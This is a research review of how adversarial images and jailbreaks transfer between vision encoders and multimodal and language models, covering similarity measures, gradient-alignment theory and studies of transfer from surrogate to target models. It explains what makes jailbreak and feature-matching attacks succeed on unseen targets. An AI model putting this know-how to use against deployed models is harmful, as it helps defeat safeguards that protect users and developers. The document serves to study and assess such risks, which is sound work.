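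The appendices to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* include one experiment on pairs of vision encoders. It compares models of different widths within the DINOv2 family, and within a family of Vision Transformers called AugReg, on the same 1,024 pictures. The chance threshold for CKA rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88). The width bias therefore affects real vision encoders, and any study that uses uncorrected CKA to compare a small surrogate with larger targets will overstate how similar the larger ones are to it. The experiment tests the correction, not whether capable encoders are more alike, and the paper doesn't repeat the comparison of 78 vision models.

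That earlier result would probably hold after a correction for width, since it used the neighbour score, whose chance level stays near 0.01 at any width. Its main weakness is that the weak and strong models had different training data. Null calibration does not correct for this, because shuffling the images removes only the similarity that two models would have by chance, not the similarity that comes from learning from the same photographs.

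Koepke and colleagues provide better evidence about vision encoders, from a check on their main result. To find out whether the neighbour score falls in large collections for any two models, they ran the same test on pairs of models that take the same kind of input. With up to a million images, a smaller DINOv2 encoder and the largest one agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 35% to 45% of queries. DINOv2 and CLIP ViT-B/16, which have different training recipes, agreed less often, but their agreement was also far more stable than the agreement between image and text models. Scores for pairs with the same kind of input fell by at most half, while the score between images and text fell about fiftyfold.

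Vision encoders also agree on more than broad categories. Koepke and colleagues ranked all pairs of ImageNet pictures by distance under each of two models and correlated the rankings. For DINOv2 and a language model, the correlation was 0.75 when they used only the three directions along which each model's embeddings vary most, and 0.55 when they used all directions. For two vision models, using all directions lowered the correlation by only 0.02. This is good evidence that separately trained encoders represent ordinary images alike, which is the first step in the explanation of transfer.

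The evidence that encoders become more alike with size is thinner. Across six pairs of vision models, the neighbour score was highest within a family and lowest for pairs that involved small models or different families. This fits Huh and colleagues' finding that capable models agree more. It also gives reason to doubt that a small public surrogate would closely match a large commercial encoder, since the two would usually differ in family as well as size. Six pairs are too few to separate the effect of size from that of family.

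The choice of pictures changed the scores as much as the choice of models did. The six pairs scored between 0.48 and 0.68 with one picture from each ImageNet class, and between 0.73 and 0.82 with twenty. The scores were higher with twenty because an image's neighbours in every model could then be pictures of the same kind of object. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* states that a representation is the product of a model and the data it receives, so the models alone are unlikely to explain how similar two representations are.

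*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Laure Ciernik and colleagues, ICML 2025) compared 64 vision models to test whether the pairs that were most alike on one set of images were also most alike on others. Similarities between self-supervised models were more consistent across image sets than those between models trained on labels or on captions.

CLIP belongs to the last group. Two CLIP-style encoders that are very similar on one set of photographs may be less similar on another, relative to other pairs. A similarity score measured on Wikipedia pictures or ImageNet is therefore an uncertain guide to how similar a CLIP surrogate and its target are on the photographs an attacker chooses, even before the attacker alters them.

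## What kind of similarity an attack needs in order to transfer

The similarity scores discussed so far compare how networks represent unaltered images, but transfer depends on how they respond to altered ones. How similar two networks must be for an attack to transfer depends on where the attack acts and what it is meant to make the target do. The required similarity can be high, since a large set of attacks failed to transfer even between models with the same vision encoder.

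### Image jailbreaks that worked only on the attacked models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for single images that would do this for many different requests. They used more than 40 open multimodal models, mostly from Prismatic, a family that pairs a few vision encoders with a range of language models. Each model also has a small trained connector that turns the encoder's output into visual tokens.

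"Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models" reports that every image computed on a single model jailbroke that model but had little or no effect on others. Sharing a vision encoder or a language model with the attacked model made no difference. Images computed on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on every model outside the group.

Attacks transferred partially to near-copies of the attacked model. Four models started with the same CLIP encoder, language model and connector weights, but three had extra training data. An image computed on the first model raised the others' scores for harmful and helpful answers, as judged by Claude 3 Opus, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the first model itself was about 87.5%. Further training weakened the effect. An image computed on a model after one pass through its training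 data scored only about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack.

Attacks did not transfer at all to one near-copy, which had the same starting weights but was trained by adjusting the connector alone before adjusting the connector and language model together. Even an image computed on eight of the models most similar to it failed, although images made this way transferred almost fully to the other near-copies. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a strong sign that transfer depends on how the encoder's output enters the language model.

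They also suggest that there are so many possible images that some will work as attacks on any one model, or any eight, without exploiting anything that other models share. By their rough count, a text attack of 20 tokens has at most about 10<sup>100</sup> possibilities, while a 512 × 512 image has about 10<sup>2,000,000</sup>.

This can't be the whole explanation. A perturbation budget of 16/255 leaves up to 33 possible values for each colour channel of each pixel, which still allows about 10<sup>1,200,000</sup> images of that size. Feature-matching attacks have nearly as much freedom by this measure, yet they transfer.

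Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some image attacks have transferred. Their survey of earlier work lists Zhao and colleagues' feature-matching attack and two studies whose images made models misidentify what was shown. It also lists a 2024 study by Niu and colleagues that reported transferable jailbreak images. But when Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the prompt from one of that study's examples without an image, it produced almost the same harmful answer, so the image can't have been responsible.

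### Two networks with the same outputs and different coordinates

Some of the same researchers later proposed a general explanation. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal representation. Their mathematical example is a network that turns an input *x* into a list of *H* internal numbers, φ(*x*), then multiplies each by a weight and adds them up:

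$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

A second network holds the same information in different coordinates, and its final weights compensate for the difference:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w,\qquad \tilde f(x)=w^\top Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x)=f(x)$$

Here *Q* is any invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The two networks give the same output for every input, including every altered image, so an attack on the pixels transfers perfectly.

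If the attacker adds the same change δ directly to each network's internal numbers, the first network's output moves by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$, which is usually a different amount. For example, the first network might store the deciding quantity in its first internal number, while the second network stores it in its second. Raising the first number would then change the first network's answer but not the second's.

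When *Q* is a random rotation, the size of the loss follows from geometry. The most effective δ of a given length points along *w*, and the fraction of its effect that survives in the second network is

$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2}=\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between *w* and its rotated copy. *R* is zero on average, because the change is as likely to push the second network the wrong way as the right way. Its average absolute size is

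$$\mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

At *H* = 768, a common width, this is about 0.03, so an internal attack would typically keep about 3% of its strength, and half the time it would work in reverse. Gupta and colleagues prove a bound under which the chance of keeping at least 20%, in either direction, is less than one in two million.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as the paper acknowledges, and no two separately trained networks give identical outputs. But the example shows that two networks can behave identically and still have almost none of the similarity that an internal attack needs.

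### Tests on trained networks

Gupta and colleagues first tested the distinction on ten ResNet18 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Each reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They computed single changes that could each be applied to many images of one class to make a network assign them to another. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that had not been attacked. Changes to an internal layer's activations worked on the attacked networks but mostly failed on the others. They occasionally transferred at the first layer, where the networks may not yet have diverged much.

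The pixel changes in this test were large. The smallest limit was 0.25, which on the usual scale from 0 to 1 is about 64/255, four times the limit in the attacks on commercial models. A change that large might transfer because it visibly depicts part of the other class, so the test is weak evidence about subtle changes.

For language models, the internal attack was a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors fed directly into the model, which no user could type. Soft prompts computed on one model rarely affected separately developed models of the same width. But they did transfer among thirteen variants of one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which Gupta and colleagues made by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving copies during training.

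Across 100 pieces of text, the average cosine similarity between any two of the thirteen variants' representations of the same text was above 0.9. For separately developed models, it was below 0.05. CKA separated the two cases much less clearly. It was above 0.99 for the variants, but some separately developed pairs also scored as high as 0.99, while others scored about 0.4.

CKA misses the difference because it compares only the dot products between one model's representations of different texts. Rotating all of a model's representations leaves every one of those dot products unchanged, so CKA between the original and the rotated version is exactly 1. The cosine between a text's original and rotated representation can meanwhile be close to zero. A soft prompt is a list of particular numbers in particular places, so it needs the coordinates to match. (The high CKA scores may also owe something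 to the raised chance level for wide representations, since 100 texts is a small sample.)

The thirteen variants had matching coordinates, but they also had nearly the same weights and presumably behaved alike in most respects, so the transfer of soft prompts between them doesn't show that matching coordinates were the cause. Isolating the effect of coordinates would require rotating a model's internal representation, adjusting its weights so that its outputs stayed the same, and attacking both versions. The Llama experiment only approximates this comparison, which the mathematical example makes exactly.

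Gupta and colleagues again used the Prismatic family to test multimodal models. Text jailbreaks computed on two of its models transferred to the others with success rates from 0 to 100%, and seemed to transfer more successfully between models whose language models were from the same family. The choice of vision encoder seemed to matter little, which is expected because these tests included no images.

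They also traced where the models' representations of images differ. After the connector, no two models had similar representations of the same 100 pictures. By the language model's final layer, the representations were highly similar again in models that shared a language model. When they attacked the visual tokens directly, bypassing the encoder and connector, the attack transferred. They conclude that the connectors transform images too differently for image jailbreaks to transfer, which is consistent with the earlier failure on the model whose connector had a separate first stage of training.

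Gupta and colleagues describe images as acting on the language model like changes to its internals. This analogy is limited because an altered image is an ordinary input to the whole multimodal model, so in their mathematical example it would transfer perfectly. In practice it doesn't, which means that the models compute different functions of that image. The coordinates after the connector may explain why, but the two-network calculation doesn't cover this case.

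### Forcing an answer and changing what the image appears to show

A jailbreak image must make a language model answer a request that may be unrelated to the image. The image is computed using one model's encoder, connector and language model, so it can depend on peculiarities of all three. Normal training would not give another model the same peculiarities.

Feature matching requires much less of the target. Suppose the chosen image shows a sports car. The target's connector has already learned to turn its encoder's output for sports cars into tokens that the language model can describe. If the altered image produces a similar output from that encoder, the connector and language model will process it as a sports car, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about either of them.

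This would reconcile the two sets of results, and some evidence supports it. The *Robust CLIP* attacks transferred between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which shared only their encoder, but jailbreak images failed to transfer between Prismatic models that also shared an encoder. However, the experiments used different models and allowed different amounts of change to the images, so the attack's goal isn't the only possible cause. Gupta and colleagues note that the attacks known to transfer between multimodal models differed from their own. Some changed the image's visible meaning, some produced generally toxic text without making the model follow harmful instructions, and some aimed at a particular output instead of working for every request. The researchers say it is still unclear which of these differences determines whether an attack transfers.

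### Why a rotation doesn't stop feature matching

Two separately trained contrastive encoders will usually have different coordinates. This is less of a risk for feature matching than for a soft prompt, because the attacker never sends an embedding to the target. The target computes its own embeddings of the altered image *x′* and the chosen image *t*, and the attack depends on whether those two embeddings are alike.

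Let *f* be the surrogate encoder and *g* the target's, and suppose that *g*(*x*) = *Qf*(*x*) for some rotation *Q*. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so

$$\cos\big(g(x'),g(t)\big)=\cos\big(Qf(x'),Qf(t)\big)=\cos\big(f(x'),f(t)\big)$$

If a rotation maps the surrogate's features onto the target's, the match that the attacker achieved on the surrogate is the same on the target, and the attacker doesn't need to know the rotation. This is also true of attacks that match patch-level features, provided that a single rotation relates those features in the two encoders.

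If *f*(*x′*) exactly equalled *f*(*t*), any encoder whose output depended only on *f*'s output would also give the two images the same embedding, even if it stretched or bent the space. Real attacks achieve only an approximate match. A rotation keeps that match equally close because it preserves distances, but stretching can turn it into a poor one.

There is good evidence that contrastive encoders are related in roughly this way. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 with a version trained on LAION-400M, and CLIP ViT-L/14 with SigLIP and with FLAVA. For each pair, they looked for the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that best mapped one model's embeddings of pet photographs onto the other's. Applying it raised the average cosine similarity between the two models' embeddings of the same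 photograph from near zero to roughly 0.8–0.9.

The rotation also worked on data it wasn't fitted to. A rotation fitted only to images brought the two models' caption embeddings closer together, and one fitted to pet images also worked on Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects. About 10 to 15 pet classes were enough to find the rotation. More flexible transformations gave higher cosine similarities on the images but carried over poorly to captions.

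The cosines of 0.8–0.9 are partly due to how the embeddings are shifted. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues subtract each model's average embedding before rotating, then add the target's average back. This raises the cosines but has little effect on whether a photograph ends up nearest to the right class. The match is also far from exact, since two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine of 0.85 are about 0.55 apart.

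A more serious limit is that all of these were natural images. The calculation above needs *g*(*x′*) = *Qf*(*x′*) for the altered image as well. Suppose that the rotation is perfect for the chosen image but off by a vector *e* for the altered one, so that *g*(*x′*) = *Qf*(*x′*) + *e*. With embeddings of length 1,

$$\cos\big(g(x'),g(t)\big)=\cos\big(f(x'),f(t)\big)+e\cdot Qf(t)$$

The last term can be as low as −‖*e*‖, so a small error does little harm but a large one can eliminate the match. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues prove that if two models agree on image–caption similarities, tested against a small set of reference images and captions, then a single rotation relates the models. But the proof covers only the images on which the models agree, so it doesn't extend to images that an attacker has altered.

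Work on image classifiers gives reason to doubt that similarity on ordinary images automatically extends to attacked ones. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that, for any image, it is easy to find another that looks entirely different but has nearly the same representation in a standard network. Feature-matching attacks, which alter an image so that its representation matches another image's, rely on the same weakness. In robust networks, which are trained to resist small changes to the input, matching the representation tends to produce an image that looks like the one it matches.

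*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) tested whether pairs of networks make the same predictions on an image that has been altered until one network represents it much like a second, chosen image. The more robust the networks were, the more their predictions agreed. With standard networks, the altered image still looked almost exactly like the original, while with robust ones it contained visible parts of the chosen image. The networks may therefore agree because of what the changes depict, which fits the idea that a transferable attack is a kind of faint drawing. These networks were classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, so the result may not carry over fully to CLIP.

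### The first-order rule

Agreement on altered images sounds hard to assess without attacking both encoders, but for small changes it comes down to their input gradients. Let *F*(*x*) be the surrogate's score for the attacker's goal, such as the cosine between the image's embedding and the chosen image's embedding. Let *G*(*x*) be the target's score for the same goal. A small change δ to the pixels moves the two scores by approximately

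$$\delta\cdot\nabla F(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\delta\cdot\nabla G(x)$$

where ∇*F* and ∇*G* are the input gradients. The length of a gradient is how fast the score rises in its direction.

Suppose that the attacker may choose any δ of total length ε. The best choice for the surrogate points along its gradient, δ = ε∇*F*/‖∇*F*‖, and the effects are

$$\text{on the surrogate: }\;\varepsilon\|\nabla F\|\qquad\quad\text{on the target: }\;\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla F\cdot\nabla G}{\|\nabla F\|}=\varepsilon\|\nabla G\|\cos\theta$$

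where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Dividing the second by the first gives the rule:

$$\frac{\text{effect on target}}{\text{effect on surrogate}}=\frac{\|\nabla G\|}{\|\nabla F\|}\,\cos\theta$$

The derivation comes from *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), which instead divides the attack's effect on the target by the effect of a direct attack, ε‖∇*G*‖, leaving only cos θ. If the target's gradient is twice as long as the surrogate's and their cosine is 0.1, the attack has a fifth of the effect on the target that it has on the surrogate, and a tenth of the effect of a direct attack on the target.

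A cosine of 0.1 between two encoders' gradients is far above chance. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and two unrelated directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.002. Attacks can therefore transfer between encoders whose gradients are far from parallel, if they fool the surrogate by a large enough margin.

The rule also confirms the result for rotations. If *g* = *Qf* for altered as well as natural images, the scores *F* and *G* are the same function of the pixels, so their gradients are identical and the ratio is 1.

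The length of the target's gradient can also affect transfer, independently of similarity. A target with a long gradient is easier to fool with any change that points partly in the right direction. Demontis and colleagues found that, within each type of handwritten-digit classifier they tested, versions regularized to reduce overfitting had shorter gradients and were harder to attack. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) reports that adversarial images tended to transfer better when the target's gradient at those images was larger, regardless of how the attacker had made them. The researchers measured this on their own models because commercial services don't reveal gradients. A high success rate against a commercial model could therefore mean that its encoder resembles CLIP or that the encoder is unusually sensitive.

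The rule is only approximate. With a limit on each pixel instead of on total length, the best small change moves every colour value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient. The effect on the target is then

$$\varepsilon\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\nabla F_i)\,\nabla G_i$$

so alignment still matters, though the cosine no longer measures it exactly. And 16/255 may not count as a small change. Gradients can turn as the image moves, and *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) reports that the gradients of surrogate and target are often poorly aligned, and can drift further apart as an attack proceeds. Gradients compared at the original photograph may therefore overstate how well the finished attack will transfer.

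### Two encoders that agree on every natural image

An invented example shows how little the similarity of two encoders on natural images says about their gradients. Let each image consist of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and suppose that in every natural image *x*₂ = 0. Two encoders each output a single number:

$$f(x)=x_1,\qquad g(x)=x_1+10\,x_2$$

On natural images the two outputs are equal, so any reasonable similarity score would be perfect. An attacker isn't confined to natural images. The gradient of *f* is (1, 0), with length 1, and the gradient of *g* is (1, 10), with length √101, or about 10.05. The cosine between them is 1/√101, or about 0.0995. With a change of total length ε, the attacks have these effects:

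| Attack computed on | *f* moves by | *g* moves by | Effect on target ÷ effect on surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | ε | ε | 1 |
| *g* | 0.0995 ε | 10.05 ε | 0.0099 |

An attack from *f* changes only *x*₁, which both encoders use, so it moves *g*'s output as far as *f*'s. An attack from *g* is almost entirely a change to *x*₂, which has no effect on *f*. If moving an output by 1 is enough for an attack to succeed, then with ε = 1 the attack from *f* succeeds on both encoders, while the attack from *g* succeeds only on *g*.

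The cosine between the gradients is the same in both directions, so the attack transfers in only one direction because the gradients differ in length. In either direction, a transferred attack has only about a tenth of the effect of a direct attack on the same encoder. That is enough to move the sensitive encoder by 1, but not the insensitive one.

The example depends partly on the limit on total length. With a limit on each number separately, the attack from *g* would change *x*₁ and *x*₂ by ε each, and would move *f* as far as a direct attack could. A small variation restores the failure. Let natural images be those in which the two numbers are equal, much as neighbouring pixels in photographs usually are, and let

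$$f(x)=x_1+x_2,\qquad g(x)=11x_1-9x_2$$

Here *f* responds to overall brightness, while *g* also responds strongly to tiny differences between neighbouring pixels. Natural images in this example never contain such differences, so the two outputs are again equal on every natural image. An attack from *f* raises both numbers by ε, which changes both outputs by 2ε. An attack from *g* raises the first number by ε and lowers the second by ε, which changes *g*'s output by 20ε and leaves *f*'s unchanged.

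Comparing encoders on clean images can also understate how well an attack transfers. If natural images vary independently and equally in *x*₁ and *x*₂, the outputs of the original encoders, *f* = *x*₁ and *g* = *x*₁ + 10*x*₂, have a correlation of only about 0.1. Images that are close together in one encoder's output would often be far apart in the other's. An attack from *f* still moves *g* exactly as far as it moves *f*, because the encoders are the same and only the images used to compare them have changed.

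## Studies that measure similarity and transfer on the same models

Among image classifiers, the similarity of two networks' input gradients predicts attack transfer well, though not completely. There is much less evidence on CLIP-type encoders, which attackers now use as surrogates. One experiment made models more alike to test whether attacks would then transfer better, but it used language models and text instead of images.

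### Gradient similarity and smoothness in image classifiers

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, trained the same network design in many different ways and measured how well attacks on each version transferred. Their surrogates were ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each dataset, they tested the attacks on four target models with other architectures.

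They measured the cosine between the surrogate's and the target's input gradients on unaltered images. They also measured the surrogate's smoothness, which depends on a term that the first-order rule ignores:

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx \ell(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Here ℓ is the network's error, which an untargeted attack is meant to increase, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. A network is smooth if the largest eigenvalue of *H* is small. The gradient at the original image is then still a good approximation of the gradient some distance away.

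The table gives each measure's correlation with the attack success rate, averaged over the four targets. The last column gives the share of variation in success rates that the two measures explain together.

| Dataset | Perturbation budget | Gradient similarity | Surrogate smoothness | Explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 84% |
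| ImageNette | 4/255 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 77% |
| ImageNette | 16/255 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 79% |

For individual targets and budgets, gradient similarity and smoothness together explained between 69% and 92% of the variation. Gradient similarity matters most when the changes to the image are small. At 16/255, the usual budget in attacks on commercial models, smoothness was a slightly better predictor on CIFAR-10, probably because the final adversarial image is far enough from the original that the gradient has changed direction.

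Attacks could succeed even when the gradients weren't very similar. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the gradients of a normally trained ResNet-18 and a VGG16 target averaged only 0.141, though that is about ten times the typical value for two unrelated directions in images of that size. At 16/255, untargeted attacks succeeded against the VGG16 on 91% of images, and targeted attacks on 54%.

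Higher gradient similarity also does not always mean more transfer. Zhang and colleagues trained some networks with Mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images. A Mixup surrogate had a gradient cosine of 0.160 with a Mixup target, compared with 0.038 for a normally trained surrogate, so a shared training method can make gradients more similar. But the normally trained surrogate misled the Mixup target in 69% of untargeted attacks, compared with 54% for the Mixup surrogate. Smoothness may explain this, since Mixup and similar methods mostly made the CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth.

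A surrogate's accuracy correlated only weakly with how well its attacks transferred, with correlations between −0.26 and 0.29. The training methods that gave the smallest gap between performance on training and test images produced some of the worst surrogates. These results are weak evidence against the idea that more capable surrogates make better attacks, because all the surrogates for a dataset were the same size and Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept their accuracy reasonably high.

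Miller and Vosoughi had already found a similar pattern by following networks through training (*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, 2020). They saved copies of five kinds of CIFAR-10 classifier as training progressed, computed attacks on the copies, and tested the attacks on separately trained targets of the same five kinds. For each pairing, they correlated gradient similarity with the target's accuracy after the attack. The correlations ranged from −0.53 to −0.99, so attacks tended to be more successful when the gradients were more similar.

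Attacks transferred best from surrogates that were only partly trained. Attacks crafted on the best partly trained ResNet-18 cut the targets' accuracy to 2–6%, versus 16–27% for the fully trained version. Gradient similarity often stayed high late in training while transfer got worse, so it doesn't explain this difference alone. The network's error was smoother, meaning it had lower curvature, at the best point for transfer than at the end of training.

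Miller and Vosoughi's regression on gradient similarity and curvature explained 68% of the variation in accuracy after attack. That figure somewhat overstates how much those two measures explain, because the regression also included a separate constant for each surrogate architecture. Their significance tests are less informative than they look, since successive copies of one network aren't independent observations.

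Both studies mainly address which surrogate an attacker should choose. Forecasting transfer to frontier models requires knowing how transfer changes when the surrogate stays the same and the target improves. Gradient similarity might predict that change too, but the correlations in these studies come from varying the surrogate against a fixed target. Measuring gradient similarity also requires the target's weights, so only a commercial model's developers can apply it to that model.

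### Why single attacks remain hard to predict

Even a good prediction of the average success rate leaves the outcome for a given image uncertain. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 102 CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They computed matching sets of attacks on two of the networks and tested both sets on the other 100.

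The two surrogates gave the same result in 80% of cases for untargeted attacks and 82% for targeted ones. Much of this agreement came from attacks that failed with both surrogates. When Katzir and Elovici left out the images that misled no target, agreement fell to 27% and 14%. A surrogate with the same architecture and training data as the target therefore poorly predicted which attacks would work.

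Those lower figures probably overstate the problem. Leaving out failures removes many of the cases in which the surrogates agreed. The attack method also produced images that were only just across the surrogate's decision boundary, so a slight difference in the target's boundary could undo the attack. Feature matching minimizes the distance to the chosen image within the budget, which may make its results less erratic.

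How well an attack transferred depended heavily on the starting image. In a similar experiment on handwritten digits, the share of target models that an attack fooled had a standard deviation of 0.02 among attacks on the same image, but 0.18 across all attacks. An average success rate can therefore combine images on which attacks nearly always transfer with images on which they rarely do.

Katzir and Elovici also tried the digit attacks on random forests, which classify images by the votes of many decision trees. The attacks fooled the forests 74% of the time, compared with 8% for neural networks that shared the surrogate's design and training data. The study didn't measure similarity, but a forest is surely less like the surrogate than those networks are. A less similar target can therefore be easier to fool if it is very sensitive.

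They conclude that transfer poses little threat when a failed attack has serious consequences for the attacker, as it would for someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition. That conclusion is reasonable for an attacker with one chance, but less relevant to one who can send a model many images and needs only some of them to work.

### Language models, and a test of causation

The clearest evidence that similarity on ordinary inputs can predict transfer comes from text jailbreaks. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open-weight language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model.

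Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it met the harmful request. A prompt's strength on the source model was its average score over the ten answers. A prompt counted as succeeding on the target if its best answer there scored at least 0.5. Angell and colleagues calculated the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed. A probability of 0.5 would be no better than guessing. This measures whether the same prompts work on both models, not how many work.

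To measure similarity, they listed the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless instructions under both models. Their score is the number of neighbours that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on either. This makes it lower than the mutual nearest-neighbour score for the same overlap. Two models that share 59 of every 100 neighbours would score 59/141, or 0.42, instead of 0.59.

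Pairs of very similar models never had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity on harmless text therefore seems to be sufficient but not necessary for transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, only six of the 20 models are that large, giving 15 distinct pairs, and three of those six are 70-billion-parameter Llamas. Angell and colleagues also measured similarity at the layer where it best predicted transfer, so the relation may look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

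This correlation could arise even if neither similarity nor transfer causes the other. Models from the same family may share training data and safety training, which could give them similar representations and also make them vulnerable to the same prompts. An intervention tests whether similarity affects transfer by changing how similar two models are and checking whether transfer changes too.

Angell and colleagues made a source model more similar to a target by training it to imitate the target's answers to harmless instructions. The training data also included the source's own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its safeguards, but none of the target's responses to such requests. In each of three pairs of models from different families, the similarity score rose by at least 0.10 and transfer improved. The largest rise in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to going from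 about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to 59.

The fixed set of jailbreaks and the target stayed the same, so the same prompts worked on the target before and after the training. The measure rose because a prompt's strength on the source became a better predictor of whether it worked on the target. Angell and colleagues tested transfer more directly by computing new attacks on the source before and after it learned to imitate the target. The attacks computed afterward transferred better in every comparison.

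The ICLR 2026 version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, describes this as evidence that greater similarity causes greater transfer. The experiment shows that having the source imitate the target increases transfer, but the similarity of their representations may not be the cause, because imitation also changes the source's answers and perhaps which requests it refuses. Transfer also didn't closely follow similarity, which rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. Having the source imitate an unrelated third model would help show whether the gain depends on becoming more like the target.

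The result supports the fourth claim in the explanation from convergence, that similarity makes attacks transfer, but only indirectly for images. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* also reports that prompts asking a model to play a character transferred far more often than prompts written in a cipher. Role-play prompts are ordinary language that any capable model can interpret, so models that represent harmless text similarly may well represent these prompts similarly too. Altered images contain pixel patterns that natural photographs don't, so two models may represent them differently even if they represent photographs similarly.

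### CLIP encoders trained to resist attack

An experiment on CLIP shows how unequal transfer between two encoders can be. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used three surrogates: OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and two versions of it that other researchers had retrained to withstand changes of up to 4/255. One of these versions, FARE, comes from *Robust CLIP*. The attack is untargeted, meaning that it moves an image's patch-level features away from their original values, not toward those of a chosen image.

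Mei and colleagues measured the damage with CIDEr, which scores how closely a model's captions match captions that people wrote for the same images. Unlike an attack success rate, a CIDEr score is lower when the attack is stronger, and it can exceed 100 on clean images. In the table, the perturbation budget is 8/255 for the two LLaVA models and 16/255 for the others.

| Surrogate | LLaVA with standard CLIP | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
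|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| Standard CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA (retrained) | 22.1 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE (retrained) | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

The attack on standard CLIP almost completely ruined the captions of a LLaVA model that contained the same encoder, but did almost nothing to one with FARE. The attack on FARE cut the score of LLaVA with standard CLIP by about two thirds. It also harmed the other three models more than the attack on standard CLIP did. For example, it lowered Qwen-VL's score by 27%, compared with 5% for the attack on standard CLIP. Three of the four LLaVA and OpenFlamingo models with retrained encoders scored slightly higher under the standard CLIP attack than on clean images, but differences of a few points mean little because the clean scores use all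 the test images and the attacked scores only 500.

Under the first-order rule, transfer can be one-sided like this when one encoder is much more sensitive than the other, as in the two-number example. Here, standard CLIP is the sensitive encoder and FARE is the insensitive one.

The neighbour score, CKA and the cosine between two gradients have the same value whichever model is the surrogate, so none of them alone can predict that attacks will transfer from FARE to standard CLIP but not back. Predicting this also requires a measure that differs between the two encoders, such as smoothness or gradient length.

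Mei and colleagues explain the result similarly. They measured how far features moved during an attack. Attacks on FARE changed standard CLIP's features substantially, while attacks on standard CLIP hardly changed FARE's. They infer that attacking a robust encoder requires changing features that many models depend on. That would fit the idea that transferable changes act as a faint drawing, though this attack has no chosen image to draw. The experiment shows that attacks made on a robust surrogate can transfer better, but not how similarity contributes, because they didn't measure the encoders' similarity.

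Work on classifiers suggests that making a surrogate more robust improves transfer only up to a point. Zhang and colleagues found that training a surrogate against small adversarial perturbations improved transfer, but training it against larger ones eventually made transfer worse. As the perturbations grew, the surrogate's smoothness improved quickly and then levelled off, while its gradients kept becoming less similar to the targets'. Higher transfer is not by itself evidence of greater similarity, because retraining can improve transfer while making the gradients less similar. The best amount of robustness may differ between a CLIP surrogate and a small classifier.

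### A proposal to choose test surrogates by CKA

In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (November 2025) proposed using CKA to choose which surrogates to attack a model from when testing it before release. Developers would use more than two surrogates, including at least one that closely resembles the model and one that doesn't. They would then fit a regression to the results to estimate the risk from other surrogates.

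They reason that similar surrogates may expose mostly the same weaknesses, so a mixed set should cover more. For image networks of a common type, they suggest counting a CKA of about 0.55 or more as high and about 0.35 or less as low. These cut-offs mark the ends of the usual range in an earlier study, where most pairs of architectures scored between 0.32 and 0.57. Transfer is not known to change at either cut-off.

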